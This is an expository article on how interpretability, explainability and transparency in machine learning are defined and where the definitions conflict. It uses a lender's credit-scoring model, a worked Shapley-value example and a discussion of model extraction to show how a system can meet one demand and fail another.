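# Interpretability, explainability and transparency in machine learning: what each demands, and how far practitioners pursue them

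## Why do people ask to understand machine learning systems?

People who want to understand a machine learning system may ask for interpretability (a model whose workings they can follow), explainability (reasons for a particular output) or transparency (information about how its developers built and tested it). Writers often use these terms interchangeably, although a system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a company can publish every parameter of a model that nobody can understand, or keep a very simple model secret.

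People ask to understand even models that perform well. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a corporate IT division whose model sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories with close to 95% accuracy. People still distrusted it because nobody could tell them why it got the remaining complaints wrong. The paper also describes engineers at a semiconductor manufacturer who wanted to learn from their model as well as predict with it. Once they had a small model of chip quality that they could read, they tightened control of some of the process variables it identified, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

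### Trained models and their parameters

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules that turn an input into an output. In machine learning, a developer chooses a general form for the rule and leaves many of its numbers, called parameters, unset. A training procedure then uses examples with known answers to adjust the parameters until the outputs are close to those answers. A trained model is the general form with its parameters filled in.

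Banks use such models for credit scoring. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, defines credit scoring as modelling that produces a number or a yes-or-no verdict on a customer's creditworthiness. The training examples are past borrowers, and the known answer is whether each of them repaid. The trained model uses a new applicant's details to estimate the chance that she will default (fail to repay).

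Some trained models are easy to follow. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone who has the weights can see how much an existing debt lowered an applicant's score. A small decision tree applies a few tests in order, such as whether income is above £50,000, and a reader can trace an applicant's path through them.

Models become harder to understand as they gain parameters and their inputs interact. A deep neural network passes its inputs through several layers of calculation, and the effect of one input comes to depend on the values of many others, so a reader can learn almost nothing from a single parameter. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), points out that advanced models can have more parameters than training data points. It also cites research suggesting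 that people can understand only about seven rules at a time. Traditional credit scores used a few variables, such as income, employment history and repayment record, but newer ones may draw on hundreds of interacting variables, according to *Explaining Explainability* by Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025).

Another difficulty is that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can give different answers to the same question. They generate text by computing probabilities for the next word and drawing one at random from the likely candidates.

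A person who could follow a finished model might still not know why training produced that model and not another. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the problem of understanding a model's predictions (prediction opacity) from that of understanding why training produced the model (learning opacity). It attributes learning opacity partly to features that neural network training shares with complex natural systems, including feedback and sensitivity to starting conditions. Most requests for understanding concern the finished model, and the other terms in this area were developed with it in mind.

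### Three sources of opacity

Complexity is only one reason why a person may be unable to see how a system works. In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, the gap between people who write code and people who do not. The third is the way machine learning algorithms operate at scale, which can prevent even experts with full access from understanding a system. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adapts Burrell's list to government oversight of AI.

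Secrecy, rather than the complexity of the scoring model, kept an Austrian consumer from learning how her credit score was produced. A mobile phone provider had refused to give her a contract, or to extend one, because of a negative score from the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Bauer and colleagues report that she later obtained a score showing very good credit standing, but no clear account of how the earlier one was produced. The firm cited trade secrets. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that trade secrecy was not an absolute ground for refusing her an explanation.

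Secrecy can also prevent a lender from understanding its own tools. Many financial firms buy models from outside suppliers, who may be reluctant to reveal how the models work. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the respondents only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and third-party models were the reason.

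Burrell separated the sources of opacity to match each with a remedy. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and education or an adviser who can read the model helps with technical illiteracy, but these remedies do little about complexity. In October 2026, for example, the French company Mistral published the weights (learned parameters) of its Large 4 model, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Anyone can now download and inspect them, but no one can read a trillion numbers and say what the model will do. Engineers often call a model a black box when a person cannot follow its path from input to output, whether because it is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. It helps to ask which they mean, because publishing a model removes the secrecy but not the complexity.

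### One lender and one refused applicant

Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a trained model and refuses one applicant because of a poor score. At least four people now have different questions about the model.

Data scientists want to find the faults in the models they build, because a model can score well in testing for bad reasons. Bauer and colleagues recall an image classifier that separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background of the pictures. Researchers noticed the flaw only because they examined which parts of the image drove its answers. A credit model might similarly put an implausible weight on some detail of the application form. One financial institution's data science team, whose work Arya and colleagues supported, settled on four questions for each of its models: which features (input variables) matter most in general, which of them drove a given decision,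 what is the smallest change that would alter that decision, and whether similar inputs get the same decision.

The loan officer has a narrower concern, which is whether to follow the system's recommendation. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, suggest that an officer could gain confidence by looking at similar past applicants and what happened to them. But an officer may also prefer not to see an explanation. *Preference for Explainable AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, had participants play loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's default predictions. Some explanations showed that the AI marked applicants down for being women or not being White, and participants who learned this went against its profit-maximizing advice more often. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants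 sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when the experimenters presented them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics, so simple lack of interest is unlikely to be the reason. People's wish to understand a system therefore seems to depend partly on what they stand to lose by understanding it.

The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her, whether the refusal was a mistake, and what she could do about it. The lender may have given the model wrong data about her, or the model's decision logic may be flawed, and she needs different information to detect each. Belton and colleagues separate these two kinds of mistake in their experiments. If there was no mistake, she will want to know what to change before applying again. Here her interests may conflict with the lender's. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues,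 2018) notes that a lender may fear that applicants will game a system they understand too well.

The regulator cares less about this one refusal than about the pattern across thousands. It wants to know whether the model treats some groups unlawfully, or underprices risk in a way that could hurt the lender. Finding out may require documents on the data and testing, and the means to rerun past cases with altered inputs. Tomsett and colleagues observe that such an investigation works only if the system still responds as it did on the original date, which is costly to ensure when developers update the model continuously. Regulators also want accurate predictions. A group from a major financial regulator approached the IBM team behind *AI Explainability 360* because existing explainability rules often led lenders to leave more accurate models unused.

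These questions call for different things. The data scientist who opens the model to see how it combines income with debt relies on its interpretability, the degree to which a person can follow how a model reaches its outputs by examining the model itself. The applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" wants explainability, the capacity to give a person understandable reasons for a system's outputs, whether or not anyone can follow the model itself. The regulator who requests documents wants transparency, the disclosure of information about a system, such as its data, design, testing, limits and use. A regulator may well want all three, though, and a loan officer can often manage with explanations alone. Some authors, including Arya and colleagues, use "explainable" and "interpretable" more or less interchangeably.

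### Tools for meeting the demands

The lender could have avoided much of the difficulty by choosing an inherently interpretable model, one whose own decision logic a person can read. Short rule lists and small scoring tables are typical. The *AI Explainability 360* team submitted a model with just two rules of three conditions each to a public contest on home equity credit lines.

If the lender wants to keep a complex model, it can use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure produces the explanation after training. Such an explanation can be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the model's general behaviour. The applicant might receive a counterfactual, which states the smallest change that would have reversed the outcome. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of telling a mortgage applicant that the lender would have approved the loan if her average debt had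 been 15% lower.

Feature attribution is a common form of post-hoc explanation that gives each input a score for its contribution to an output. An insurer might tell a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The best-known methods are SHAP, named after Shapley values, and LIME, which makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

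A separate procedure generates these accounts, so they may be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model did. An explanation that attributes the applicant's score to her income is unfaithful if the model relied on her postcode instead, even if it sounds sensible to her and the loan officer. Faithfulness is hard to check because the field has no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

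Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the internal parts of a neural network and the computations those parts carry out, somewhat as an engineer might take apart an undocumented machine to work out what it does. Feature attribution, by contrast, can be done without examining anything between the input and the output.

A model card is a short public document describing what a model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it fails. It serves transparency, but a lender's model card could be excellent and still explain nothing about why the lender turned down a particular applicant.

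### Practitioners, and what they say and do

Practitioners are people who build, test, deploy or maintain machine learning models as part of their job. At the lender, they include the data scientist, the engineer who connects the model to the application system, and the staff who check the model before release. Large financial institutions typically have dedicated teams for these checks. At Mistral, practitioners include the people who trained Large 4. The loan officer uses a model but is not a practitioner, and neither is the applicant or the regulator.

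Tomsett and colleagues divide the creators of a system into owners, who hold the intellectual property, and implementers, who are usually the owners' employees or contractors. Owners ultimately decide how far to open the system to others. The person who signs a policy on explainability is therefore often not the one who would carry it out, and may not know whether anyone has done so.

A survey in which data scientists rate explainability as important is evidence of what they value, and a company handbook that demands explainable models is evidence of a requirement. Neither shows that anyone did the work. To meet the handbook's requirement, someone at the lender has to decide what needs explaining and to whom, choose a method, run it, check that the result is faithful to the model, and show it to the loan officer or the applicant. Arya and colleagues remark that the data science team's four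 questions were more concrete than a bare requirement that "the model should be able to explain its decision". A team can endorse that requirement without answering any of the four questions.

The central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires the same care in its standards for banks' models. Banks must not treat a third-party model as fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. This requirement is strict on paper, but showing that banks follow it would take evidence such as a count of the models they have rejected under it.

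Practitioners may also do more than they or their companies profess. A data scientist may look at feature attributions every week to debug a model, without calling it explainability and without any policy that requires it. A survey of values or a review of company policies would miss that work.

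## How are the three terms defined, and where do the definitions conflict?

Examining feature attributions counts as interpretability work under some published definitions and as explainability work under others. The definitions differ in substance as well as wording, since some describe a model, some describe what a person understands, and others describe the information a developer releases.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noticed that machine learning papers often called models interpretable without defining the term. He concluded that the term was ill-defined and covered several distinct ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept".

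### Following the model itself

Lipton divided interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else one can learn from it. He uses "transparency" to mean that a person can understand the model, not that its owner discloses it, so even a secret model could be transparent.

Lipton considered transparency at three levels. The strictest is simulatability, which applies to the whole model and requires that a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. The two-rule credit model in *AI Explainability 360* easily meets this standard. A large decision tree is a harder case. Nobody could hold the whole tree in mind, but the prediction for any one applicant uses only a short path through it. Lipton suggested that simulatability may need two versions, one based on the size of the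 model and one on the computation needed for a single prediction.

Decomposability requires each part of a model, whether input, parameter or calculation, to have an intuitive meaning. This rules out models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs. Lipton warns that intuitive meanings can mislead. For example, the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weakened immunity.

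Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a single solution, even on new data. Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep networks. Algorithmic transparency is roughly the opposite of learning opacity, the difficulty of knowing why training produced one model rather than another.

The popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks depends on which of these properties is meant. A linear model does better on algorithmic transparency, but it loses simulatability if it has thousands of inputs, and decomposability if engineers have to process its inputs heavily to match a network's accuracy. Lipton thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

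Later authors kept Lipton's list but changed the meaning of "algorithmic transparency". In both *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the term covers how a model gets from input to output, but not how it is trained. Suppose a lender uses a heuristic search to find a small decision tree. Anyone can trace an applicant through the tree, so it is algorithmically transparent under the newer definition. It may not be under Lipton's, because nobody can say in advance what tree the search would find in next year's data. According to *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), Lipton's other two levels, simulatability and decomposability, correspond to what other authors call "global" interpretability of the whole model and of its modules, respectively.

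The philosopher Kathleen Creel divides transparency along different lines. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and users' lack of expertise, and so deals only with the last of Burrell's three sources of opacity, the kind that defeats skilled people with full access. Such people may lack any of three kinds of knowledge:

- functional transparency: knowing which algorithm the program carries out;
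- structural transparency: knowing how the code carries it out;
- run transparency: knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

Creel argues that each of three forms of transparency can occur without the others: knowing the algorithm, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run. Astronomers on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages and found coding errors by comparing the results. They had known which algorithm they were using, but not fully how the code carried it out. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, and reading the code would not reveal this. In a small neural network, an engineer can trace how every unit responds to an image and still not know what rule the network has learned.

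Creel also objects to Lipton's definition of simulatability. A person who can trace one input to its output may have picked an easy case, such as an input that immediately produces an error message. Creel therefore asks for knowledge of how the parts work together, which would let a person anticipate how the system treats inputs nobody has traced.

### Giving reasons for an output

Post-hoc interpretability, Lipton's other category, covers explanations in words or pictures, comparisons with similar cases, and accounts of what affected the model's output near a particular input. These can be useful even if they do not show how the model works. Lipton points out that humans are interpretable only in this sense. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but nobody can inspect the brain process that led to it, and the reasons may come from a different process.

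In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person or present it in terms that the person understands, though they concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". They argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, which they distinguish from uncertainty. For example, a lender can put a margin of error on an estimated chance of default, but it may be unable to write down everything it means by a fair decision. Sorting letters by postal code needs no explanation, because the problem is well understood and mistakes do little harm.

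Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, try to separate interpretability from explainability. They define interpretability as a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and note that other authors call it transparency. They define explainability as an active characteristic that covers any step a model takes to clarify its workings.

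Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' own list of definitions blurs this line, because it defines interpretability as an ability to explain, which sounds active, in nearly the same words as Doshi-Velez and Kim. The list also requires an explanation to be an accurate proxy for the system that made the decision. Yet the definition of explainability they finally adopt requires only details or reasons that make the model's functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience. An explanation that attributes a rejection to an applicant's income when the model relied on her postcode is clear, so it could meet that definition, but it is not an accurate proxy. The definitions therefore differ on whether explainability includes faithfulness to the model.

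The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws the boundary elsewhere, between models that people can understand directly and black boxes that need a second method to explain them. In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc (2023) draws on Rudin to define interpretability as a given person's capacity to understand a model's decision process by considering only the model, and defines explaining as presenting information about that process that would otherwise stay hidden. Rudin favours directly understandable models for important decisions. Leblanc thinks the two approaches complement each other, since even a readable model does not show which training examples influenced it most.

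### What a particular person understands

Leblanc's definition of interpretability refers to "a given person". Two people may judge the same model differently, so interpretability may not be a property of the model. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, finds the same ambiguity in transparency, which some authors treat as a property of AI systems and others as dependent on what people are in a position to know.

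Tomsett and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which a system can clarify the causes of its outputs, and transparency as the extent to which it provides information about its internal workings and training data. They define interpretability as how much of that explanation and information a particular agent takes in and can use, so whether a model is interpretable depends on the person. The past borrowers whose records trained the lender's model never see its outputs, so explanations of those outputs don't help them and only transparency can.

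Authors who agree that a person must understand something disagree about what that is. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) collects several definitions of interpretability. Miller defines it as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision, and Kim as the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's decisions. An officer who has processed thousands of applications might reliably predict the model's refusals without knowing what causes them. The model would be interpretable to that officer in Kim's sense but not in Miller's.

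### Knowledge of the world outside the model

A proposal from public health researchers makes interpretability the hardest of the three to achieve. Tomova, Gilthorpe and colleagues, in *Defining the transparency, explainability, and interpretability of algorithms*, attach a question to each term:

- Transparency (what is in the model?) requires enough information about how developers built the model, which variables it includes and why, and where they trained, tested and deployed it.
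- Explainability (how does the model work?) requires that people can give a technical account of how it computes an output. A model must be transparent to be explainable.
- Interpretability (why does the model work this way?) requires both of these, plus knowledge of the context and of how the variables relate to one another in the world.

An example Lipton takes from earlier research shows what the last requirement adds. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Someone who reads the model can see that asthma lowers the score, but to know why, they have to know that hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively, which the model doesn't record. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed urgent care might withhold the treatment that had kept asthma patients alive.

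Tomova and colleagues consider such misreadings common in health and social science, and argue that fairness ultimately requires causal knowledge. Their definition also implies that a person could follow every calculation in a model and still find it uninterpretable, which contradicts Leblanc. According to *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, Pearl, a leading theorist of causation, makes a similar demand of explainability, which he holds requires a causal model of the environment. The terms are easy to confuse, even for people trying to define them. In the published abstract by Tomova and colleagues, the entry for interpretability ends by calling "explainability" the richer form of understanding, evidently by mistake.

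### Official definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates the three terms by what, how and why. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* groups "Explainable and Interpretable" under one heading and puts transparency with accountability under another. An online note, *Transparency vs. Explainability vs. Interpretability*, paraphrases NIST's three questions as follows. Transparency is about what happened, and concerns how much information about a system is available to the people who deal with it. Explainability is about how the system made a decision, and through what mechanisms. Interpretability is about why it made the decision and what the output means given the system's purpose.

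The resemblance to the public health proposal is partly superficial. A loan officer who knows that a score of 580 falls below the lender's limit, and that the score estimates the chance of default, understands what the output means for the lending decision. Tomova and colleagues would also want to know why people with that applicant's history tend to default.

Both schemes also conflict with Leblanc's, because they assign the workings of the model to explainability. Rogha (2023) does the same in *Explain to Decide*, where explainability covers the "how", meaning the model's internal procedures, and interpretability covers the "why", meaning the relation between inputs and outputs. Leblanc instead calls it interpretability when someone understands the internal procedures by reading the model.

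Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lists "transparency and auditability" and explainability separately. The first includes telling people that an AI system is in use and what it is for, and letting authorised parties inspect the system, reconstruct what happened and verify that developers built and ran it as intended. The report's example is a city that uses a model to prioritise inspections, publishes a plain description and a model card, and keeps logs so that auditors can replay key decisions. Explainability is the ability to give an understandable rationale for outputs, including the main factors behind them. The list has no entry for interpretability, so being easy to read counts for a small scoring table only where it helps to meet one of the other entries.

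*Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, a technical specification published in September 2025 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses explainability as the umbrella term. It defines explainability as the property of an AI system that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. A note adds that the methods include enabling people to form interpretations as well as producing explanations. The specification therefore counts inherently interpretable components, alongside post-hoc methods, among the technical approaches to explainability.

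### Are the terms synonyms, and is explainability the broader one?

The table sorts these definitions by the property they describe. Different names in the same row refer to the same property, and a column with entries in several rows shows that one word is used for several properties.

| Property | Authors who call it interpretability | Authors who call it explainability | Authors who call it transparency |
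|---|---|---|---|
| A person can follow how the model works | Leblanc; Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Tomova and colleagues; Rogha | Lipton; Barredo Arrieta and colleagues |
| A person can get understandable reasons for an output | Doshi-Velez and Kim; Lipton (as "post-hoc interpretability") | Tomsett and colleagues; Stanford HAI | – |
| Information about the system's design and use is available | – | – | Tomova and colleagues; Stanford HAI; NIST |
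| A particular person has understood and can use what the system provides | Tomsett and colleagues | – | – |
| A person knows the causes at work outside the model | Tomova and colleagues | Pearl, in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* | – |

Some writers use the terms as synonyms. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) note in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* that Miller equates explainability with interpretability. Leblanc observes that papers often use "interpretability" for what Leblanc calls explainability, though not the other way round.

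Interpretability and explainability are different properties. A person can follow a two-rule credit model by reading it, even if it comes with no explanations. A deep network that comes with a SHAP chart for every refusal gives that person reasons, but they still can't follow the model itself. Anyone who uses one word for both properties will need another way to distinguish these models. Transparency in the sense of disclosure differs from both, since a lender could publish a full account of its data and testing for either model, or for neither.

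The claim that explainability is the broader term has more support. ISO/IEC takes this view, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call explainability "a broader concept", and Čyras and colleagues call it "a more general concept". Čyras and colleagues describe explaining an object as producing details or reasons that give an agent a second object that is easier to interpret. If the first object is a deep credit model, the second might be a list of the three factors that counted most against an applicant. Under this definition, explainability extends to models that nobody can interpret directly, but it still relies on interpretability because someone must be able to interpret the list.

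However, a "broader" concept can be one that covers more systems or one that demands more of them. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues seem to mean the first, since a post-hoc method can explain a model that is not interpretable. Gilpin and colleagues, whom Čyras and colleagues quote through another review, treat interpretability as one part of explainability. The other part is completeness, which requires a system to be able to defend its actions, answer relevant questions and withstand an audit. By that definition, fewer systems would be explainable than interpretable.

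Other authors treat interpretability as the broader term. For Lipton, post-hoc explanation is one kind of interpretability, and for Tomsett and colleagues, interpretability draws on both explainability and transparency. Which term is broader is therefore a matter of convention. ISO/IEC says it chose its umbrella term to help organisations comply with rules, whichever label those rules use.

### Does the field need fixed definitions?

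Some researchers think the disagreement would do little harm if authors stated the purpose of their explanations. Čyras and colleagues start from what the recipient will do with an explanation, which they treat as more fundamental than who the recipient is. Lipton asks that every claim about interpretability specify a definition, but not that all papers use the same one. He also asks papers that offer post-hoc explanations to state an objective and show that the explanations achieve it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concentrates more on research practice than on definitions, arguing that unverified intuition can lead researchers astray.

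This approach appeals to a lender for the same reason as the data science team's four concrete questions. Staff can check a requirement such as "An applicant must be able to tell which entry in her file to correct", which uses none of the three terms.

Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that researchers should agree on definitions. They reviewed 58 papers on the challenges facing explainable AI and found that the need for more formal definitions and methods was among the challenges raised most often. Researchers use different names for the same concept and the same name for different concepts, which makes results harder to share. Saeed and Omlin also ask how anyone can tell whether a new method explains models better than an old one without a satisfactory definition of interpretability. They define explainability as providing insights to an audience that needs them,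 and interpretability as the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience knows. This differs from all three published distinctions they quote to show the lack of agreement.

Stating the purpose of interpretability does not settle how to compare models. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few input features with one that uses few prototypes (typical past cases). Both might serve the same purpose, but the purpose doesn't show which is easier to understand. They propose tests, mostly with people. In one, people receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In another, they also see the output and say what change to the input would produce a different one. The most demanding tests use real experts on real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses, and the least demanding use no people and measure a stand-in such as the number of features.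 Two teams that define interpretability differently can still compare their methods by running the same test, so the difficulty of comparing methods seems to be a better argument for common tests than for a common definition.

Purposes can also be poor guides. If a lender's stated purpose is to reassure applicants, a plausible but false explanation may do so, and Lipton warns that designers may end up optimising for such explanations, deliberately or not. Anyone stating a purpose therefore also needs to say whether the explanation must be faithful.

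Rules need fixed definitions more than research does. Researchers can define a term on the first page of a paper, but a bank required to make its models "interpretable" may have no definition to go by. The bank could satisfy Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition by supplying a SHAP chart with every decision, but a supervisor who shares Leblanc's view of interpretability would reject the same models because nobody can follow them.

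## Can a system meet one demand and fail another?

A SHAP chart gives a refused applicant reasons for the decision, but two models can produce identical charts for her and still give different results when she reapplies.

### Explained but not understood

Suppose the lender's model estimates the risk of default from two facts about an applicant. Let a be 1 if her income is low and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if her credit history is short and 0 otherwise. Model A computes

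risk = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.4ab

and the lender refuses anyone with a risk of 0.35 or more. The last term is an interaction, which raises the risk only if an applicant has both problems. Low income alone gives a risk of 0.3 and a short history alone gives 0.2, so the lender approves applicants with just one problem. An applicant with both has a risk of 0.8, and the lender refuses her.

Anyone could follow model A by reading its formula, but the applicant sees only the explanation. Model A is also a simplified example of models with thousands of interactions, which nobody can follow.

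To explain the refusal, the lender computes Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here they divide the 0.7 by which the applicant's risk exceeds that of a reference applicant with neither problem. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ w(S) × (v(S with i) − v(S)), where w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. There are n features in all, and |S| of them are in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The formula gives the change in output from switching feature i from its reference value to the applicant's, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be switched one at a time.

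Two features have only two orders, and each gets a weight of one half:

- **Income:** switching it first raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.3, and switching it second raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.8. The average of 0.2 and 0.6 is 0.4.
- **Credit history:** switching it first raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.2, and switching it second raises the risk from 0.3 to 0.8. The average of 0.1 and 0.5 is 0.3.

The lender can therefore tell the applicant that her low income added 0.4 to her risk and her short history added 0.3. Now consider model B, which has no interaction:

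risk = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3b

It gives her the same risk, 0.8, and the same attributions, 0.4 and 0.3. But the two models would give her different risks if she fixed one of the problems.

| Change before reapplying | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Income no longer low | 0.2, approved | 0.4, refused |
| History no longer short | 0.3, approved | 0.5, refused |
| Both | 0.1, approved | 0.1, approved |

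The Shapley calculation splits model A's interaction of 0.4 equally, giving 0.2 to each feature, but in the model the whole 0.4 disappears if either problem does. An applicant who has only the attributions cannot tell which model she faces, so she doesn't know whether raising her income would be enough, as she would if she had the two formulas. Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

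SHAP usually starts from the model's average prediction instead of a single reference applicant. To treat a feature as unknown, it averages the output over values that the feature might take. Exact calculation soon requires too much computation, since 20 features form more than a million sets, so the software usually estimates the values. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the output, absent features contribute zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when a change to the model makes that feature matter more. None of these properties guarantees that an attribution predicts what happens when an applicant changes something.

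The ambiguity remains even when the explanation starts from an average. Suppose a fifth of past applicants had low incomes and, independently, a fifth had short histories. Model A and a model that computes 0.02 + 0.44a + 0.34b would then both give the refused applicant SHAP values of about 0.35 for income and 0.27 for history. The second model would still refuse her if she fixed only one problem.

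Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It covers any method whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and which scores each feature as if it stood alone when the model has no interactions. SHAP meets both conditions. For any attribution a feature might receive, and any way the output might respond to small changes in that feature, some model has both. So without further assumptions, using the attribution to infer whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output is not guaranteed to beat random guessing.

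The theorem assumes features that take many values and a flexible class of models, such as neural networks. It does not apply to linear models, for which attributions do reveal how the model responds. It also concerns the worst case, which ordinary training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP did little better than chance at identifying whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output. Simpler methods that examine only the neighbourhood of the input, such as LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data, but not on images.

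An insurance example in *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) shows the same gap. A model predicted a loss ratio of 0.40 for one policyholder's building, against an average of 0.32. The policyholder could change only four of the ten features on the SHAP list, and their contributions added up to about −0.002, so changing them seemed to offer almost no gain. Yet a search found four alternative configurations of the building that would cut the prediction to between 0.34 and 0.17. Three of these configurations changed the type of basement, which had a negative SHAP value and so appeared to be lowering the prediction already. This is a single illustrative case, but *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) makes the same complaint about credit, where SHAP and LIME describe why an applicant counts as high risk but not which changes would be enough to alter that.

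Lenders may nevertheless use such attributions to choose the reasons they give for a refusal. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a procedure that compares a refused applicant with others who passed and treats the group of features with the largest Shapley value as the leading candidate reason. The paper warns that the values can add up exactly even if the comparison applicants were poorly chosen. A large value for revolving credit also does not show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

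The attributions for model A account exactly for the comparison with the reference applicant, but whether they are faithful depends on how one measures faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of these measures, infidelity, changes the input and squares the gap between the predicted and actual change in output. If the applicant's income is no longer low, the attribution predicts that the risk will fall by 0.4. It falls by 0.4 under model B but by 0.6 under model A, so the infidelity for that change is 0 for B and 0.04 for A. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure must be justified by the setting. For an applicant deciding what to change, a measure that changes one thing at a time seems right,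 and by that measure model A's chart is less faithful than model B's.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of choosing a question and then running the model repeatedly with altered inputs. The lender could use this to find a counterfactual, and would tell the applicant to fix either problem under model A and both under model B. This answers her question but does not amount to understanding the model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old whose bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She would probably assume that saving more would also work, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. With a complex model, either assumption can be false, and she cannot tell from the counterfactual whether it is.

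### Interpretable but not transparent

A lender's staff may be able to read a model that outsiders never see. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) try to keep such a model hidden while still giving applicants true reasons. They call a model "transparent" if outsiders could easily reconstruct it, which is a narrower meaning than disclosure in general.

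The threat is model extraction, in which an attacker submits invented applications, records the decisions, and trains a copy, called a surrogate, on the results. Explanations make this easier because each one can reveal the decision for a whole group of applicants. Studies covered by the review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that attackers needed fewer queries when they had explanations as well as predictions.

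Zhong and colleagues work with decision sets, which are unordered collections of rules. Each rule is a list of conditions, and the lender refuses any applicant who meets every condition of at least one rule. If one rule is "income under 5K", staff can find it and see why the lender refused someone. But quoting that rule to the applicant would also tell an attacker that the lender refuses everyone with an income under 5K.

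Their method, Faithful Defense, avoids this by adding conditions to the rule. An explanation counts as faithful if it includes every condition of a rule that the applicant meets, and it may also include other conditions that are true of her. An applicant aged 20 could therefore receive the explanation "income under 5K and age at most 20", even though age is not part of the rule. Zhong and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the lender could have split the rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for people over 20 without changing any decisions. The explanation would then match one of the rules exactly.

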